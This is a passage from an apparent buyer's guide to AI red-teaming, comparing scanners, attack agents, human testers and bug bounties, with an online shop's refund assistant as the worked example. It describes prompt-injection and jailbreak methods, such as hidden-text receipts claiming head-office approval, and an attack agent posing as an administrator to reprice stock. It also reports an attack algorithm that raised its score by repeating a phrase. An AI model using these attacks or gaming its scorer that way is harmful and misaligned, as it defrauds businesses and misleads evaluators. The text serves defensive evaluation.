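Old attacks make good regression tests, which check that a change to a product hasn't brought back a fault its developers had fixed. A red-teaming firm can rerun them after each update without inventing new ones. Timm and colleagues recommend turning every jailbreak that red-teamers discover into a reusable template for this purpose.

Real attackers have no reason to care whether an attack is original. FAR.AI estimates in its announcement that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching. Wei and colleagues cite studies that found jailbreak prompts in ordinary use as well as in laboratories. If a fraudster can defraud the shop with a jailbreak from a public forum, the shop needs to know about it, even if finding it took the vendor no ingenuity.

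A well-known attack may deserve a higher risk rating than a new one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system rates the attacker's gain separately from how easily someone could find and use the jailbreak, so a public attack scores higher for likelihood. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

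Other scores leave out novelty. 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of AI weaknesses, scores a jailbreak by the share of AI companies and models it affects, how easily it adapts to other subjects, and the quality of the output. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a tactic that works on 7 of 10 models from 3 of 5 companies and scores 6.95 out of 10. A two-year-old jailbreak could get the same score, so a vendor that quotes one has shown how widely an attack works but not who discovered it.

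None of this justifies paying expert rates for recycled attacks. Going by FAR.AI's figures, the random search against Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700 in model fees. That leaves out the work of building the software, but a vendor that runs an existing scanner doesn't do that work either. In the earlier invented example, a thorough engagement cost the vendor £60,000. A buyer who pays close to that for running a library of existing attacks is paying for time the vendor didn't spend on the buyer's system.

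A fixed library can also give the wrong picture of a model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a test of 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. The rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from a relatively high level with single prompts to about 8% in conversation, the lowest of the 15 models. A buyer comparing the two with only single prompts might have seen little difference.

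Some of the increase for Gemini may come from the extra chances a conversation gives an attacker, though Nova's result shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Most of the conversational results relied on well-known techniques, such as role-play and rephrasing a refused request. An expert's fee can therefore be worth paying even if the report contains no new techniques, provided the testers adapted existing ones to the system they were testing.

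### Running a free scanner first

The shop can find out how much a vendor adds by running a free scanner before the engagement starts. Erez and colleagues' scans with Garak cost under $15 each, although someone also has to set up the scanner and check its results. The shop would run the scanner on the same version of the assistant that the vendor will test, through the same interface, and keep every message and reply. It can learn something about the model it rents from public results such as Gray Swan's new Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, but those results don't cover the shop's own receipts and refunds.

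The shop should send each prompt several times, because a single try can easily miss an attack that works only sometimes. Otherwise, the vendor could get credit for a discovery by resending the same public prompt. The scanner's judge may also have marked a successful attack as a failure, so the shop should search the full log before accepting a finding as new.

Under the contract, the shop can then pay a modest fixed fee for confirming known weaknesses and a bonus for serious ones the scanner missed. Suppose the vendor reports 14 findings, eight of which exploit weaknesses the scanner had already found. Of the other six, three are the same attack reworded. The vendor has therefore found four new weaknesses, and the shop pays bonuses for those that are serious.

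The shop has to decide whether to show the vendor its scanner results. Sharing them saves the testers from spending paid hours repeating the scanner's work, but withholding them lets the shop check whether the vendor finds what a free tool found. In this example, the vendor missed one of the nine. One miss could be bad luck, but five would call for an explanation. If the shop withholds the results, it can leave a dated copy with a neutral third party so that neither side can later dispute what the scanner found.

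A vendor can still beat the check by running a different public library, or a paraphrased version of the same one, and claiming whatever the shop's scanner missed. This is easier if the scanner is old and AI companies have already patched their models against its prompts, because it will find very little and simple rewordings will look like new attacks. The shop can use two up-to-date scanners, ask the vendor to name its tools and the source of each attack, and search public repositories for distinctive phrases from the findings. Those searches will catch copied text but not a careful paraphrase, so for the most expensive findings the shop should also ask the tester how they developed the attack and what they tried before it worked. A tester who developed the attack against the shop's assistant will have a log of failed attempts showing how the attack changed.

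## Human and automated testing compared

A log of failed attempts also shows how a tester searched. People and software search differently, so a vendor's choice between them affects what it finds and what it charges. Vendors disagree about whether software can replace experts, and the studies they cite often compare testers who worked under very different conditions.

### Four ways to search

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether anyone can get a refund without returning the goods. A fixed scanner sends the prompts in its library in a set order. If the assistant answers the fortieth prompt by saying it can only refund damaged items, the scanner sends the same next prompt it would have sent after a flat refusal.

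An adaptive attack algorithm uses the replies to improve its attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues built one for *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that keeps a pool of attacks. In each round, a language model rewrites a few of them based on how earlier versions did, another model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the best. The reply about damaged items would probably score higher than a flat refusal, so the next round would contain more stories about damage. However, the algorithm is built to raise the score, and a higher score doesn't always reveal a weakness in the defence. Another attacker in the paper, which had to make a model say a particular phrase, learned to repeat the phrase many times because that raised its score, although it revealed nothing about the defence.

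An attacking AI agent is a language model that has a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own next step. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to carry out attacks. It writes an attack to a file, sends it to the target, reads the result and edits the file. It can also write code to produce variations, and in one test it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. The agent in *AutoRISE* (2026) rewrites the program that generates its attacks, so it can change its whole strategy as well as the wording.

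A human tester can also change the goal. For example, a tester who reads that the assistant refunds damaged items might ask who checks the damage, and send a photograph of somebody else's broken vase. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews exercises in which people used judgment to turn context into attacks, while agents needed detailed instructions about attack methods. However, the agents could work through any interface, while people mostly worked through simple ones.

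### What a fair comparison holds equal

Comparing the success rates of human and automated testers requires the same goals, access and judge for both. If a human tester's fraud counts only when the assistant's reply gives no hint of it, the software's fraud must meet the same rule. Differences in access can matter even more. GPT-Red often has access to the target's full record of actions and the probabilities behind its choice of words, which a person using the shop's chat window can't see.

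Equal effort is harder to define, because the result depends on whether effort is measured in attempts, time or money. Suppose the shop's vendor runs software that makes 2,000 attempts overnight for £100 and gets 10 fraudulent refunds, while one of its testers makes 40 attempts in a day for £800 and gets two. The tester succeeded on 5% of attempts and the software on 0.5%, but each refund cost £400 to obtain by hand and £10 by software. A vendor can choose whichever figure favours the service it sells, and neither includes the cost of setting up the software or checking its results.

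Two programs can also use different amounts of computing per attempt. *AutoPI* (2026), a comparison of automated prompt injection attacks, gives each attacker the same amount of computing because 100 attempts by one method can use less computing than 10 by another. The comparison still isn't fully equal, because one attacker had trained beforehand and its developers didn't report how much computing the training used.

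Automated testing can look ineffective when its budget is small. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), researchers tested agents that operate a web browser, using an automated attacker limited to five queries for each combination of task and attack template. The attacker never succeeded, and the test cost about $10. The researchers conclude only that the cheapest kind of automated attack failed within that budget. A vendor of human testing could cite the failure without mentioning how little was spent.

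### The Crucible study

The best-known evidence for automation comes from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, a model is given a secret and told not to reveal it. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. It counted how often a user eventually solved a challenge, so each result in the table covers one user's work on one challenge.

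| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| With both | 187 | 63.1% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |

The study has several strengths. Everyone had the same goal on a given challenge, and the website confirmed solutions with signed tokens, so judging errors were unlikely. Automated users had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so their advantage wasn't confined to a few.

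But users chose their own methods, and somebody who writes a script to attack a model probably knows more about language models and is keener to solve the challenge than the average visitor. People also directed most of the automation, so the study compares people who used programs with people who didn't. It doesn't compare people against software working alone.

Persistence is an even bigger problem, because automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, 8 independent attempts would have about a 15% chance of at least one success, and 472 would almost always produce one. The challenges varied too much in difficulty for those figures to be predictions, but persistence alone could produce a large gap in success rates.

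The researchers' labelling method makes the two effects impossible to separate. They first labelled every session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and every session of 10 or fewer as manual, regardless of whether a person or a script sent the requests. For less obvious cases, they used a classifier that relied most heavily on the number of requests, and then two language models that read the sessions. One model labelled 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

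Mulla and colleagues also report that manual solutions were often 5.2 times faster than automated ones. Their median times, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, imply a difference of nearly eight times. Both figures are weak evidence of relative speed on the same task, because people who solve a challenge in two minutes have no reason to write a script for it. The researchers acknowledge this bias. Their results for individual challenges are even less reliable. They say automation was twice as fast as manual work on a challenge called "popcorn", but their table lists no manual solutions to it.

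A company hiring a vendor would also want a stronger human benchmark. About 41% of Crucible's users never solved a challenge, and most of the challenges ran on older models such as GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and makes tools for automated red teaming. Two of them later helped write *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), which presents the company's own attacking agent and reports a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout without anyone writing code. This result shows how convenient the agent is, but not whether human testers would have done worse. Dreadnode's interest doesn't make the Crucible data wrong, and the researchers published enough detail for readers to find most of these problems.

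### Two studies that favour people

Scale AI, which does commercial red teaming with human testers, published the opposite result a year earlier. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which experienced red-teamers had 240 harmful requests and up to 30 minutes for each. If the first person failed to get a full answer, or a reviewer rejected the answer, a second or third person could start again. Against three openly available defences, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

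The human testers could hold a conversation, however, while the automated attacks had to succeed in one message. More than 91% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one turn. The result therefore shows the value of conversation at least as much as that of human testers. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the rates. Software can now hold long conversations too, as in the Cisco tests of 15 models.

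One finding from the study may be less out of date. People had more success against a defence called CYGNET than against another called RR, although CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better. The automated results for CYGNET came from its developers' own tests, so the human and automated results aren't strictly comparable. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that the system with the better scanner score will also be harder for a person to break.

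Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison. They broke 12 published defences with a range of attacks, most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and ran a competition with over 500 participants. On 29 scenarios, people and the search algorithm attacked the same models and defences with the same goals. The algorithm succeeded on 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries, while for each scenario at least one person succeeded.

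The 100% is the combined result of up to several hundred people trying each scenario, while the algorithm had one run. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, even though none of them is especially good. Nasr and colleagues expect the algorithm would have done considerably better with several runs, because its results varied from run to run.

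Individual results are more relevant to a buyer who plans to hire one tester. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the algorithm, and the other two did worse than the algorithm. Even this comparison is rough, because people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

Some differences favoured the algorithm. For certain defences, it received the attack detector's confidence score after every try. It also only had to achieve the attacker's goal, while the participants had to do so without stopping the user's original request from succeeding, and the organisers rewarded them for short attacks. The study is good evidence that a varied group of people could find attacks that one run of a 2025 algorithm missed, but weak evidence that a small expert team would have done the same.

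### Current models as attackers

More recent automated attackers are stronger. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its attack agent, reports that the agent succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from a prompt injection competition run by Gray Swan, and OpenAI recreated them on its own systems.

The 84% and 13% probably measure different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the competition's results for 13 models. Even on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, people broke 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, so the 13% is probably not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke on GPT-5.1. It may instead be the average success rate of individual human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues describe their comparison in terms of averages. An agent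 that can refine an attack before submitting it should beat that average.

The conditions differed in other ways. GPT-5.1 joined the competition only for its second wave, so people had less time to attack it. In most scenarios, their attacks also had to leave no sign in the assistant's final reply. GPT-Red had already trained on attacking OpenAI's models, and counts of attempts don't include that training, which took about as much computing as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model.

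Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, wrote attacks that worked about as well as the average human attack when it couldn't test them on the target. It did much better once it could try attacks and revise them. This result is more useful to buyers because a vendor can build a similar attacker without OpenAI's training budget. The results from 2024 and 2025 therefore probably understate what software can now do.

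Software doesn't always need thousands of attempts either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks on up to 7,826 harmful requests per model, without human experts. A jailbreak counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Persistence might therefore not fully explain the Crucible gap, although the attackers in this study were far more capable than most scripts from 2024. The study can't show what human testers would have added, because it had none for comparison.

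Wallace and colleagues say their comparison of GPT-Red with people doesn't show that it is "universally better than human red-teamers", because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it never generates. They also gave it less training on images, conversations over several turns and jailbreaks.

### What each kind of tester finds

A scanner or adaptive algorithm can cover far more requests than a human tester in the same time. At the 30 minutes per request that Scale AI allowed, one person would need about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to try each of 7,826 requests once.

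A test can cover a long list without much variety in its attacks, though, and people and software often find the same weaknesses. FAR.AI's expert, for example, mostly succeeded in the same domains as a random search that used the same building blocks. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found a new kind of attack, in which the attacker's text imitates the target model's reasoning. In the Gray Swan competition, the same idea had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified among the human attacks.

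There is much less evidence on multi-step misuse of tools. Three Crucible challenges involved getting a model to run unauthorised commands, and automation had the higher success rate on each. On "turtle", the rates were 75% for automated attacks and 8% for manual ones, but only about four users had automated their attempts. The Gray Swan competition limited attackers to one planted message and the target to one turn, so its results don't cover attacks that build up over several days or pass through several systems.

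OpenAI's vending machine test most closely resembles the shop's problem. An AI agent ran the machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real system by pretending to be a trusted administrator. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

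An agent can therefore exploit business logic, the rules by which a company handles prices, orders and refunds. But people had chosen the three objectives, described the system and supplied the simulation. Choosing the objective can be the hardest part. For example, the shop's assistant might correctly follow a policy of refunding the list price, and so give a customer who paid half with a voucher the full price in cash. A scanner looking for disobedience would find nothing wrong, because the assistant followed its instructions. A tester who knows retail might quickly think of trying vouchers. An agent might also find the problem if someone told it to look for any way to end up with more money than it started with.

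The best evidence for comparing severity comes from conventional computer security. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. They also ran several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS, which they scored on its first ten hours of work, the same amount of time they had asked the professionals to spend. Each score in the table is the total for a tester's valid findings, with more points for those that were more dangerous or technically harder.

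| Tester | Valid findings | Severity score | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional overall | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 |
| Professional with the highest severity score | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 |
| ARTEMIS, using several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 |
| ARTEMIS, using mainly GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 |
| Codex, using GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional overall | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 |

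Software can find serious weaknesses, as the better version of ARTEMIS did in coming second overall. But it made more mistakes than most of the professionals, eight of whom submitted no invalid findings. Five of the GPT-5 version's 11 reports were invalid, and someone would have had to investigate each of them. The agents also struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

The software around a model made a large difference. GPT-5 did better than half the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, better than two of them in Codex, and worse than all of them in a third system. Two other agents refused the task. A buyer can therefore learn very little about how well a product works from the name of the model inside it.

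Together the professionals found 49 vulnerabilities, and nobody found more than 13. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. A buyer may therefore get more from hiring two people with different habits than from hiring one person for twice as long, and the same could be true of using a person and an agent. These were ordinary network weaknesses and the agents used 2025 models, so the exact ranking may not apply to attacks on AI systems today.

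### What a vendor's claim supports

A vendor that says its software replaces experts should say which experts it means. The average visitor to Crucible, the average entrant in a competition and three specialists with two weeks and full access are very different benchmarks. GPT-Red's success against GPT-5.1 doesn't support the vendor's claim, because OpenAI keeps that agent for internal use and no vendor can sell it.

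The claim is most believable where someone has already written down the goals, the software can practise on a copy of the system, and a reliable check, such as the payment ledger, shows which attempts succeeded. The shop could reasonably use an agent to try 200 kinds of refund fraud after every update. It would have less reason to let the agent decide which frauds matter, or to assume that the agent tests images and long conversations equally well.

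Vendors of human testing claim the opposite, that only people can find serious flaws. Their evidence comes mostly from comparisons with weaker software. A vendor with four testers that cites Nasr and colleagues' 100% result should also explain why a result from a crowd of hundreds applies to its team. Better evidence would be findings in which a tester noticed a goal that nobody had specified, along with the log of how the tester reached each finding.

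Some vendors recommend combining manual and automated testing, as do Mulla and colleagues. This may well be the best approach, but the Crucible figures don't support it, because users who combined the two succeeded less often than those who only automated. The users who combined them may have started by hand and turned to automation when a challenge proved difficult, in which case their lower success rate is not evidence of whether the combination helps.

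The shop could also run its own comparison before signing a long contract. It might give a human team and an automated service separate copies of the assistant, the same 30 fraud goals and £5,000 each to cover wages, set-up and the time spent checking results. Neither would see the other's findings, and the shop would check its ledger to determine which frauds worked. It would then give both another day to look for problems outside the list.

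With only thirty goals, a small difference, such as 14 achieved by the software and 11 by the people, could easily be chance. The shop would learn more from the goals that only one side achieved, and from whatever either side found on the extra day. If the software achieves everything the people do and the people add nothing on the extra day, the shop has some evidence for replacing those testers on that version of its assistant.

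## Crowdsourced testing: valid reports, noise and duplicates

The online shop could invite several hundred strangers to attack a copy of its assistant and pay them for what they find, instead of hiring testers. Software companies have long used similar programmes, called bug bounties, to reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. A crowd can try more attacks than a small team, but many of its reports will be wrong, trivial or repeated, and someone has to sort them.

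### From submission to payment

Suppose a participant uploads a receipt with hidden text and gets an £85 refund for goods she has kept. She submits the file, her messages, the time of the attack and a proposed severity rating. A triager, the person who sorts incoming reports, first checks that refund fraud is in scope and that the shop's logs show the exchange. The log check catches invented transcripts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty in which Anthropic required the ID of every message for this reason.

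The triager then resets the order and repeats the attack from a new account. If the receipt works 30% of the time, a triager who tries it once will wrongly reject the report in 70% of cases, but trying it ten times reduces that to 3%. Attacks that succeeded in Gray Swan's prompt injection competition often failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model.

If the refund goes through again, the triager looks for earlier reports of the same weakness, rates the severity and approves payment. Participants may dispute the decision. In a 2025 competition run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), AI judges ruled first and UK AISI handled all manual appeals, according to Gray Swan.

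Triagers also have to notice real flaws that don't fit the programme's goal. One report to Anthropic's bounty seemed to defeat the filters being tested. Anthropic traced the result to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after a filter had flagged the reply. The participant hadn't fooled the filter, but rejecting the report for that reason would have left the error unfixed.

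### Measuring signal and noise

A report is valid if it is in scope and the triager can reproduce it or confirm it from the logs, even if someone has already reported the weakness. With that definition, a buyer can calculate:

- valid-report rate = valid reports ÷ reports received
- duplicate rate = duplicates ÷ valid reports
- triage cost per unique finding = total triage cost ÷ (valid reports − duplicates)

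Suppose the shop receives 400 reports. Triagers reject 160 on first reading, then try to reproduce the other 240 and succeed with 120. Ninety of those 120 are duplicates. The valid-report rate is 30%, the duplicate rate is 75%, and the shop has 30 unique findings.

| Step | Reports | Time per report | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 400 | 15 minutes | 100 |
| Reproduction | 240 | 1 hour | 240 |
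| Duplicate check and severity rating | 120 | 30 minutes | 60 |

At £50 an hour, triage costs £20,000, or £667 per unique finding, before the shop pays any bounties. If only five findings are serious, that is £4,000 per serious finding.

The cost of junk reports depends on how convincing they are. Another 400 that triagers can reject on first reading would add £5,000 and raise the cost per unique finding to £833. If those 400 were plausible enough to need a reproduction attempt, they would add £25,000 and raise the cost per unique finding to £1,500. The valid-report rate would fall to 15% in both cases, so a buyer can't infer the cost of triage from that rate.

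### When two reports describe the same weakness

A bug in ordinary software usually has an identifiable place in the code, and two reports that lead to that place are duplicates. Nobody can point to the place in a language model that makes it obey a receipt. Suppose the shop gets these four reports:

| Report | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Receipt with hidden text claiming head-office approval | Refund |
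| B | Receipt making the same claim in different words | Refund |
| C | The same file as A | Another customer's address |
| D | Role-play in the chat window | Refund |

If the shop removes exact copies, it keeps A, B and D but loses the privacy flaw in C. Grouping by result gives two findings: refunds (A, B and D) and the leaked address (C). Grouping by technique also gives two: hidden text (A, B and C) and role-play (D).

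The shop could instead treat reports as duplicates if one repair stops them all, but then which reports count as duplicates depends on the repair. A hard limit in the payment software stops A, B and D, while removing hidden text from receipts stops A, B and C. Participants also expect payment before the shop's developers have tried either repair.

Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text was identical to another's for the same model and scenario, so an attack that differed by one character counted as new. They later found 63 successful attacks built on a single template, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An organiser could report these as 63 successes, 21 broken scenarios or one technique. The researchers also noticed that some participants might have used one strategy repeatedly, but saw no clear way to remove such repeats and left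 them in.

One wording can also expose many weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the competition with UK AISI, describes a template with a blank for the harmful request. The template produced violations for 58% of the tested behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The shop could define a finding as one combination of entry route and result, and publish that rule before the programme opens. B would then be a duplicate of A, while C and D would count separately. A reworded attack would earn a new payment only if it still worked after the repair. The shop might pay twice for one underlying cause, but participants would know in advance what counts as a separate finding.

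### What the large programmes received

In 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, attacked eight language models in a public exercise. The figures in the first row below come from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and those in the other rows come from the three papers already mentioned.

| Programme | People | What they sent | What succeeded | Prizes or payments |
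|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 submissions | 2,702 (42%) | Three graphics cards worth $4,500 each |
| Anthropic's bounty | 183 active | 113 reports | 85 passed triage (75%), but none met the full goal | $95,000 |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 (3.4%) | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection competition | 464 | 67,634 submissions from 271,588 attempts | 8,648 (13% of submissions, 3% of attempts) | $40,000 |

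The percentages have different denominators. DEF CON participants submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded, so the 42% leaves out their abandoned attempts, while the 3.4% covers every attempt.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives 2,702 as the number of submissions at DEF CON, but the slides list that as the number accepted. The slides also list an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but the rate calculated from their totals is 42%.

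The definition of a "success" also varies widely. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of DEF CON submissions in which a model got its maths wrong. Anthropic wanted a universal jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by input and output filters, to answer ten dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. The agent competition offered less than $3 in prizes per success, while Anthropic paid more than $10,000 for each report of a jailbreak that got the model to answer more than six of the ten questions.

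Anthropic chose 405 people, mostly from 800 applicants, and ran the programme through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Sharma and colleagues counted only 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked at least three. Of the 113 reports, HackerOne's triagers marked 17 as not applicable. The researchers removed nine more that attacked the wrong subject and two that participants had replaced with newer ones, leaving 85.

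Some of the remaining 75% of reports weren't successful jailbreaks. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions, and none did on all ten. When the researchers required answers about as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report met the standard on more than five.

The finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore depends partly on the threshold. FAR.AI's leaderboard required success on 75% of requests, and a report with answers to eight of Anthropic's ten questions would have met that standard. Anthropic's filters were also unusually strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't show that a filter lenient enough for customers to tolerate would have held up as well.

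Gray Swan has since repeated its prompt injection competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on AI agents as companies deploy them. Buyers might learn more about finished products from this bounty than from the earlier competition, because the competition's organisers asked AI companies to turn off their extra filters.

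### How payment rules shape the reports

A first-finder prize pays only the first person to report a flaw. It saves money on duplicates and brings reports in quickly, but it rewards people for submitting before they understand how an attack works. It also discourages later reports of the same flaw, even though those duplicates can help estimate how much the search has missed.

Paying per success rewards people for reusing attacks that work. The 2025 agent competition had 22 models and 44 scenarios, or 968 possible pairings, and gave prizes for the total number of successes as well as for speed and first breaks. Someone with one good template therefore had an incentive to try it on as many pairings as possible. In Gray Swan's later competition, four of the five most widely applicable templates each came from a single user.

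Participants may also send weak reports if they face no penalty for failure. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile industry's trade body, ranks participants by how many challenges they complete and uses success rate only to break ties. Two of three judges must approve each success. A doubtful submission therefore takes up the judges' time with little risk to the participant's rank.

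Anthropic paid participants more for reports that answered more questions, which encouraged them to target the scoring. Its AI judge compared each answer with a list of expected key points. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants either reworded the question until it was nearly harmless or got the model to write a very long answer that happened to include many of those points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was a weaker part of the system than the filters, and the weakest overall. They add that participants were paid for answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give, so a larger reward for full detail might have produced stronger attacks.

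Severity bonuses lead people to exaggerate. According to the Linux news site LWN, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer tool curl, says every report arrives labelled critical because reporters hope for a large payment. The shop could reduce this by ignoring participants' own ratings and using a published scale based on money lost or personal data exposed.

A programme can also pay for flaws its owner didn't already know about. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had to find flaws missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model is supposed to do, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that a panel from OLMo's safety programme awarded cash to participants who showed that the public documentation needed to change.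 CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) contrasts this with the previous year's search for one-off prompts. The change makes it harder to earn money from near-copies of one jailbreak, but judging whether each report reveals a general flaw takes the panel more expertise than checking a single reply.

### AI-written junk reports

Language models have made it much easier to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions…* reports that curl, which had offered bounties since 2019, received seven submissions within 16 hours in January 2026 and 20 in the first weeks of the year. Curl ended the payments that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

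He had tried other remedies first. A form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little, but not enough.

Stenberg doesn't think AI itself is to blame. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a collection of reactions to the decision, he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. A programme that managed to reject all AI-assisted work would lose such reports.

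Part of this problem should be smaller for AI red teaming. Curl's developers may need a long time to disprove a claim about their code, whereas the shop can check its ledger to see that a refund never happened. False claims are harder to dismiss when the alleged harm is in the text of a reply. For example, the triager may need a doctor to judge a long report arguing that a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous.

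AI-written reports could also flood a bounty with attacks that work. Suppose a participant's software rewords the receipt attack 400 times and every version gets a refund. Someone would have to read and reproduce all 400 reports and check them for duplicates, adding £35,000 to the shop's triage bill in the earlier example. The valid-report rate would rise from 30% to 65%, but there would still be only 30 unique findings, and the cost of each would rise to £1,833. A vendor could advertise the higher rate as an improvement in quality.

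We can't use Curl's experience to predict how much junk a screened programme like Anthropic's would attract, because Anthropic admitted only about half its applicants and allowed one resubmission per report. An open programme could ask for a small refundable deposit instead of screening applicants. If a junk report has a 1% chance of earning £500, it is worth £5 on average to its sender. If the sender lost a £6 deposit each time a report was rejected, they would lose about £1 per junk report on average, but the deposit might also put off honest beginners.

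### What a crowd adds

A crowd can include people with knowledge that a red-teaming firm wouldn't think to hire for. Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge covered languages from across the Asia-Pacific region. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), published by IMDA, the government agency that regulates Singapore's media and communications, includes a comparison of extracting a secret in English and in Khmer. In English, it took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques. In Khmer, a participant got the secret immediately by asking whether the model knew any special words. One comparison isn't enough to establish how much weaker models are in Khmer generally, but an English-speaking team would probably have missed this weakness however long it worked.

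Ordinary users also find problems that specialists may overlook because they don't look like attacks. The DEF CON organisers found that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from normal prompting, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). For example, a user could get the model to agree with a false claim by stating it confidently. The organisers point out that innocent users could do this by accident.

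The size of a crowd can be misleading, though. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of these active players solved the introductory task, but only 34%, or roughly 74 people, solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. A vendor that advertised "504 testers" would be counting nearly seven times as many people as solved the last task.

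Effort can be just as uneven among those who do take part. In Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The buyer may in effect be getting a self-selected team of 50.

### Why attempts and headcount don't measure thoroughness

Totals don't show how long each person worked on a problem. DEF CON's 2,244 participants exchanged 164,208 messages with the models. About half of those were the models' replies, so participants typed about 37 messages each on average, in an exercise with 21 challenges. Anthropic's 183 active participants spent an estimated 26 hours each, so this smaller group probably searched its narrower target much more deeply.

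Anthropic's estimate of the hours participants spent is uncertain. The researchers counted the blocks of time in which each person sent at least one query, and chose the block length by comparing the logs with 69 participants' reports of their hours. Their total was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that people may have overstated their hours. A contest that records only registrations and attempts provides even less evidence of effort.

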